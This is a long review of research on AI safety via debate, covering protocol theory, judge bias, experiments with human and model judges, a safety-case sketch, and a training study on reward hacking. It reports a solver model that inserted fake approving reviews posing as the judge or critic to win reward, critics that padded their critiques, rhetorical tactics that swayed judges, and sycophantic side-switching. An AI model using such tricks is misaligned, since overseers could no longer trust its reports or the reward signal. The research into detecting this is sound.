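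With a hundred steps, the protocol loses nearly all its power to recognise a true argument. Suppose Bob says the claim is false but gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If one step is false and Alice can't tell which, she gains 0.01 ninety-nine times in a hundred and loses 0.99 once, so her average gain is zero. If all hundred steps are true, she gains 0.01. Setting ρ to 100 would restore the guarantee, but the guaranteed reward would be only 0.0001. Splitting the argument in half in each of seven rounds brings ρ down to 2, but training would need on the order of 2⁷ = 128 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking steps at random.

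The protocol fails in a relatively safe way, because it rejects some true answers but still gives false ones no advantage. How much this matters depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4. A mathematical proof is unstable, since one false step invalidates it. The researchers suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

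Barnes, who had described the original problem, praised the theory in the discussion of the 2025 post but said it doesn't solve her examples. Those examples were about distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones that depend on every step, and the protocol gives up on both. She also acknowledged that obfuscation might be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Stability may also be hard to establish, because Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

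The first version of the theory defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others), and its main theorem was wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision bounds the error in each subclaim's unconditional probability.

Training with the protocol has not yet worked. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it on questions about long texts, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator, and stronger commercial models as the judge. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover barely changed and received mostly negative rewards. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims became less relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou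 attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't show whether they are right, because models this small struggled to split a claim coherently. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Judges with systematic errors

All of these protocols assume that the judge decides the last small claim correctly. Random errors add noise to the reward, which averages out over more debates. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the debaters influence which claim reaches the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in a hundred. If Alice can steer the debate to any of a hundred unrelated claims, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them, and training will reward her for steering the debate to it.

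In the discussion of the 2025 post, reader Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find every pleasant-sounding claim probable. Alice writes the subclaims and could word them to exploit this bias. Bob might try to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth, but those verdicts needn't be consistent, and the protocol penalises him for inconsistency. Irving agreed that systematic bias could defeat the scheme and called it a big issue.

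*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) studied this problem in recursive debates. They show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might prevent this. If seven jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 3% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all share the same blind spots. A debater who has learned those shared blind spots will exploit them.

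Language models share many of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries made up of copies of one model. On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, and mixing model families did not make the errors independent. At a correlation of 0.95, going from one juror to seven reduces the variance of the jury's average error by only about 4%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three reached 89.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

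The results for people are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that groups of people who weighted their votes by confidence went from 45.8% accuracy before a debate to 65.3% after it. No form of jury significantly helped the models. When copies of one model discussed a case, jurors in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than jurors in a wrong minority corrected theirs. Diverse panels reversed this pattern, but their jurors differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so either difference could be the reason.

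People also share biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Eight judges had looked for inconsistencies within a debater's story, and only two of them sided with the debater who exploited the bias. Training jurors to look for such inconsistencies might therefore help, but eight people are too few to establish that it would.

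### Learning what the judge accepts

Most theorems about debate describe players who already know how the judge will rule, but a model in training has to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) formalise this learning process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round the debaters receive a new question, one proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge returns a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

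In some specially constructed cases, opposed debaters can never learn the correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. The verdict reveals the correct answer only if both sides have argued well. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that make the verdict informative, but a debater who only wants to win has no reason to do so. Because the cases are specially constructed, they don't show that opposition usually slows learning. The cooperating debaters are also assumed to share the aim of being right, an aim that debate training is supposed to produce.

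The result on wrong verdicts is more worrying for training. For every constant d above 1, there are some problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge is wrong in k rounds. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k corrupted ones, its error rate eventually falls to the rate of corruption, but in debate it may never do so. This is again a worst case, but it means a low error rate for the judge doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate for the policy.

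### The safety case sketch

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in May 2025 for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent by debate and would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
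2. Near equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising past a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Claim 4 depends on the setting. One copy of the agent advises researchers and can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A few wrong answers should do little damage in this setting if the isolation holds. The argument doesn't extend to settings where one wrong action could be catastrophic, because debate training only limits how often the agent makes mistakes. Claim 3 is needed because an agent that answered honestly in training may not do so on new kinds of question.

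Claims 1 and 2 have the largest gaps. Claim 1 fails if the debaters engage in exploration hacking, which nobody can yet rule out. Claim 2 needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, but they note that it returns no answer when an argument is unstable, so it would be of little use if many research questions led to unstable arguments. Claim 2 also needs human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, that reliably favour correct answers. To make this more plausible, Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements and keep to a field where they expect people to have less systematic bias.

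Buhl and colleagues don't think the sketch can support a strong safety argument yet. They propose combining it with independent evidence, such as tests that give the agent a chance to misbehave and studies of its internal workings.

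## Debate as an aid to judges, tested on hidden texts, code and logic

Training by debate can reward honest answers only if a debate helps the judge reach the right verdict. Researchers can test this without training a model, by staging debates between people or already trained models on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. In most of these experiments no model learns from the verdicts, so the results can't show what tricks debaters would learn if they were rewarded for winning. A poor result wouldn't rule out debate, because training might make the honest side better at exposing flaws.

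### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the experimenters kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Only the debaters knew the story. Their advantage over the judge represented the gap between a very capable model and the people overseeing it.

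Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for the answers and 194 online workers to judge. The workers had 90 seconds to search the story, so the story was only partly hidden. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Showing them short passages the writers had picked raised this to 73.3%, but adding the writers' arguments gave 71.7%. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added written rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per verdict. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

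Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, and hid the story from the judge entirely. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right after 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

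When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. It was also worse than people at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer but only 60% of the time when a person did.

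A few months later, better models and prompts changed this. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, with both people and models as judges:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also selected for persuasiveness. For each turn, the model wrote up to 16 arguments, and another model picked the one that a judge would probably find most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who argue without an opponent, became more persuasive. Of the hidden-story results, this one bears most directly on reward hacking, because it shows that the effect of the same selection pressure depends on whether the model has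 an opponent. But choosing the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker pressure than a long training run.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained their debaters and compared debate with stricter baselines. In double consultancy, the judge reads two consultants who defend opposite answers but don't respond to each other. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 82.2% after a double consultancy and 73.5% after a single one. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. The chance to reply added only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

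### Why quotations are hard to fake

In the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams, the judge could tell which quotations matched the story word for word. A debater could claim that a character confessed, but it could give a verified quotation of the confession only if the story contained one. Khan and colleagues say their results depend on this check. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

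The check confirms that a quotation is genuine, but not that the writer has interpreted it correctly. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, the question is what an alien ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted genuine lines about the ship's "masters" and suggested that they were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove, and quoted a line showing that the masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

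A debater can also leave out inconvenient passages, but the opponent can quote them. Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed more of the story through quotes than their debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%. The judges who worked with consultants were still less accurate, because nobody supplied the passages that a dishonest consultant had left out.

These experiments therefore show that debate is good at bringing hidden evidence to a judge who can understand it. A judge who can see everything may still fail because the work is too difficult. There may then be no passage to quote, and a critic has to show the judge a flaw that the judge overlooked.

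### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models.

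Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Kenton and colleagues call this a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate also beat the tougher baseline of a judge answering alone when the article was hidden, but on the other tasks it gave a small advantage at best. The researchers suspect that language models' usual training favours answering questions over judging debates, so training models as judges might improve the result.

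They also let the arguing model choose its answer, as a model in training would. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by the consultant's right and wrong choices, so rewarding the consultant based on these verdicts could reinforce its existing mistakes. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

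*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed study of judges who see everything. A proposer model writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, is free to agree or disagree with the solution and explains why, so neither side has to defend something it thinks is false. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution.

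The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ground truth came from hidden tests for the programs and exact solutions for the puzzles.

The results are again in macro-F1, which averages a score called F1 over the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

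F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right solution that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution that the judge approves. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate, but has an F1 score of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

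Debate clearly raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairs of models. The last column gives the difference from consultancy in hundredths, or points:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
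| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the benefit is about 7 to 16 points. The puzzle results are less precise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from 6 to 23 points. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

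Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement against reward hacking, since every wrong solution the judge approves would earn a reward in training. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it was too strict on its own. Showing it the critic's opening as well as the solution raised its approval rate by 33 points for right solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

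Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the gain. On programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

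They tested the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that benefited, but about equal to the judge in the other two. The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so this more obvious measure didn't predict which pairs would benefit. That advantage doesn't help if the judge is already just as good at checking.

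For the second condition, they checked transcripts with correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself, for example by tracing the program on a test input. In the pairs that benefited, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of these transcripts, with or without a critic. Adding a critic lowered the rate from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B, because these judges let the critic's opinion replace their own checking.

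Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The more capable models may also be better at both criticising and judging. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis, since they have only five pairs. A further test supports the first condition. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate stayed at about 0.84. The benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the better judge had less to learn from the critic.

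In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. Developers who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict as the reward. They have reason to keep a judge because training rewards a critic for persuading. The critics in this study had no such incentive, and their errors were mostly missed flaws rather than invented ones. Training experiments such as Google DeepMind's are needed to test whether a weaker judge can cope with a critic that has learned to win.

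### Why rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's verdict matched the one given after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.846 without the rest of the debate and 0.833 with it.

The 2018 proposal needed many turns to reach a claim that the judge could check, but on these tasks the first criticism is often specific enough. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, a judge who traces the program can see the failure, whatever the proposer says. If the judge doesn't check, more speeches only give it more claims to summarise.

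Rebuttals also had little to correct, because the critics rarely objected to right solutions. A critic trained to win might invent objections more often, and the proposer's reply could then matter. For labelling solutions with models that have no such training, one independent critique therefore works as well as a full debate and uses less compute.

### Human judges and model judges

Judges often already have an opinion, a difficulty that the tests with stories and code leave out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examines this with 507 people and several language models as judges. It uses 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. A wrong general belief about a development can lead to wrong answers on specific questions. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will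 probably also wrongly answer a question about how the United States regulated them. About half of the judges started with the right general belief about their topic, and half with the wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text and no verified quotations.

People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3% before a consultancy to 48.8% after it. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than these changes make it look, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and finished only 9 points higher. With about a hundred people per condition on average, a final difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

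The results for models varied. These are the changes for models to which the researchers had not assigned any belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The title's contrast between people and models partly reflects how much each already knew. People were close to guessing, whereas the larger models had probably been trained on the facts, so a debate could teach them little and could still mislead them. This doesn't explain Gemma, which knew less than the larger models and did worse than guessing after the debate. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately less able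 than the debaters, but they did not directly vary the gap in ability.

They also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. When the belief was false, debate lowered accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 but raised it from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

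When the researchers kept only verdicts in which people reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy after a debate rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Developers could give less weight to less confident verdicts in training, although debaters would then have a reason to make judges feel certain.

### Rhetoric and human judges

The debaters in that study had no instructions to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests what happens when one debater does exploit them. Two models argued about who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical tactics: early framing, faulty reasoning, technical language or extra length. They left the other side's speeches unchanged and did not allow invented facts. Four stories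 gave 4 ordinary debates and 64 altered ones, and 369 people each judged one debate.

The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is the change from an ordinary debate, so moving a tactic from the honest side to the dishonest side would lower the honest side's share of verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

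The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the side using the tactic and moved none away, so the result covers only tactics that had already worked on a model. That makes it more relevant to training, which would also favour whatever had moved a judge. But the researchers wrote these tactics into the prompts, so the study can't show that models would discover them by themselves.

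An opponent's reply was not enough to cancel the effect. Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used a tactic. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, which suggests that warning judges might help. However, the researchers asked about tactics only after the verdict, so some judges may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it.

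Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful side went first may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. As with the verified quotations, judges did better when they relied on something neither debater could make up, though this may be because careful readers are more likely to look for it.

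### Persuasiveness and belief

Debate should favour honesty if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether they do, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed earlier, as measured by Elo ratings, which turn a record of wins and losses into a single number.

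This result is only weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that debate leads a judge to the truth. A model that believes something false would have the same advantage as one that is right. "Belief" here means only that the model gave the same answer repeatedly.

The judge's own opinions could partly explain why debaters won more often when defending what they believed. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge, Haiku, chose the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters tended to share Haiku's views, they would win more often on the side they believed even if they argued no better. In a separate comparison, another model rated the debaters' arguments as clearer and more relevant when they argued against their own beliefs.

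The models also didn't always defend what they believed. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with the models and then let them choose a side, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched without a description of the judge. In a debate, a model may therefore argue for what the judge already believes in order to win, which is the sycophancy that debate is supposed to discourage.

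Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment gives more direct evidence about truth, because its questions had correct answers. Debaters were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. But those models had been through training that encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues don't know whether the advantage would hold for a model that had learned to deceive.

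## Google DeepMind's debate training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues moved from testing debate to training with it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. They trained a model with and without an opponent, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits them with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF, but still considers exploitation of the judge an open problem.

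### The players and the judge

The policy is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been trained on example answers. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout. The judge solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that and soon overtakes the judge. Kenton and colleagues chose this gap to imitate one generation of models scoring the next.

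The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half of them serve for training, and the researchers hold back the other half to measure progress. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and the written solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
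3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The judge is told to ignore persuasive language and to treat Bob's critique with suspicion, because he may object to a correct solution.

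Alice and Bob are the same network with different prompts. For each problem, the training software picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict. It trains the network only on those versions of the turn, so about half of the training goes into solving and half into criticising.

The baseline leaves out Bob, and the judge scores Alice's solution directly. In a third set-up, a program compares Alice's final answer with the answer key and rewards her for a match. This run shows roughly how well the policy could do with perfect rewards. The other runs use the answer key only for measurement.

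### A measure of the judge's reliability

Each verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the four counts into one number:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

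The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a judge who approves everything gets high accuracy when most solutions are right. For such a judge, the MCC formula gives 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman treat as 0, the average score of a coin toss.

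Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking. These invented figures show why, with 70 right solutions out of 100 in every row:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 10 | 60 | 1 | 29 | 39% | 0.16 |

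In the second row, Alice's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, although she solves no more problems. The third row shows the opposite failure, in which the judge rejects nearly everything. The coefficient falls in both cases.

The coefficient is also a rescaled version of the covariance that measures selection pressure. In the first row, the covariance between approval and correctness is 0.126. It drops to 0.018 when Alice fools the judge and to 0.023 when Bob does, so either kind of hacking removes most of the pressure on Alice to be right.

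MCC depends partly on the share of solutions that are right, so it can fall even when the judge hasn't got worse. The effect is small here. If the judge kept approving 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a rise in Alice's accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower MCC by only about 0.02.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
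| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, or 45%. That percentage is imprecise because it is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with the answer key. If the true score with the answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because their method counts several attempts at one problem as independent evidence.

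The larger difference came after the peak. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With an opponent, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and MCC took much longer to fall. On tasks with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when the baseline had peaked, so they would probably train past that point. Comparing the peaks therefore understates debate's practical value.

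Part of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each update) to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A policy that changes more slowly will take longer to discover exploits. The higher peak suggests debate did more than delay exploits, but a baseline trained at the lower learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

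The researchers also checked for the cycles that the 2018 proposal had warned about, in which players forget how to beat old tricks. They played copies of Alice and Bob from different points in training against slightly earlier and later opponents. Alice kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. After that, their results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

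### What the unopposed solver learned

Without Bob, Alice learned to tailor her solutions to the judge. She used an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts she hadn't justified and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Her most common trick was to add remarks approving of her solution, written as if by the judge or the absent Bob. About 90% of her solutions included such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

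In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile as the boss adds new ones. The problem is to count the typing orders still possible after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 has already been typed. The right answer is 704. Alice got 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always comes next, when it may have been typed before lunch or may arrive later. Her solution went on to include several imaginary reviews that found no errors. The judge repeated her argument and approved it.

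The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during the baseline runs. Since the judge never changed, the difference must come from Alice, which had learned to write in a way that made the judge check less.

Under debate, Alice showed none of this impersonation late in training, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge worked through her solution and Bob's critique step by step. In one sample debate, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob pointed out that at this value, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected her answer. In another, Alice was right, but Bob accused her of contradicting herself. The judge redid the algebra and sided with Alice.

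The researchers admit they don't know exactly which tricks debate prevents, why the judge's performance holds up, or why accuracy stays below the level reached with the answer key.

### Tricks transfer better than mathematics

Kenton and colleagues also found that policies earned less reward on held-back problems than on the training problems. This gap was much larger when the answer key provided the reward than when the judge did, and larger still when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. With less data, the policy trained on the answer key improved faster on the training problems but ended up less accurate on new ones.

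Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. This agrees with what Yue and Vance found for answer length. A policy could therefore learn a trick from a small number of hackable problems and use it everywhere, so removing most of the hackable problems from a training set might not help much.

### The word limit as a limit on what the judge sees

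Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tends to favour long texts. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the paper that accuracy then collapsed. When Bob wins whatever Alice writes, a right answer earns Alice hardly more reward than a wrong one.

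The limit is a simple form of information-flow control. Bob can reason privately for as long as he likes, but only a short critique reaches the judge, and he loses reward in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit. This removes the feature he was exploiting. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar accuracy, so the exact limit doesn't seem to matter much in that range. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

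A word limit cuts explanation as well as padding. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and Bob can't show those to the judge even when he finds them. Kenton and colleagues see this as a real drawback and would prefer a rule, or a stronger judge, that allowed longer critiques without inviting abuse. They think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will produce players who hack the judge unless something restrains them.

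Developers could notice the crudest version of this failure without an answer key, because the critic would win nearly every debate. A critic that won only somewhat too often would be harder to notice. The baseline's failure is harder still to spot, because a steadily rising reward looks like success.

### What Bob learned

Bob often conceded that Alice was right at the start of training, but rarely did by the end. Most runs used a prompt that described him as an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another prompt told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. Both prompts led to the same behaviour, because with either one Bob received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

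His better critiques pointed to steps Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified. In others, he complained about the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't say whether numbers could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

To test a judge that can hardly solve the problems alone, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal from Alice did best, both in the judge's MCC and in Alice's accuracy. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and a single critique.

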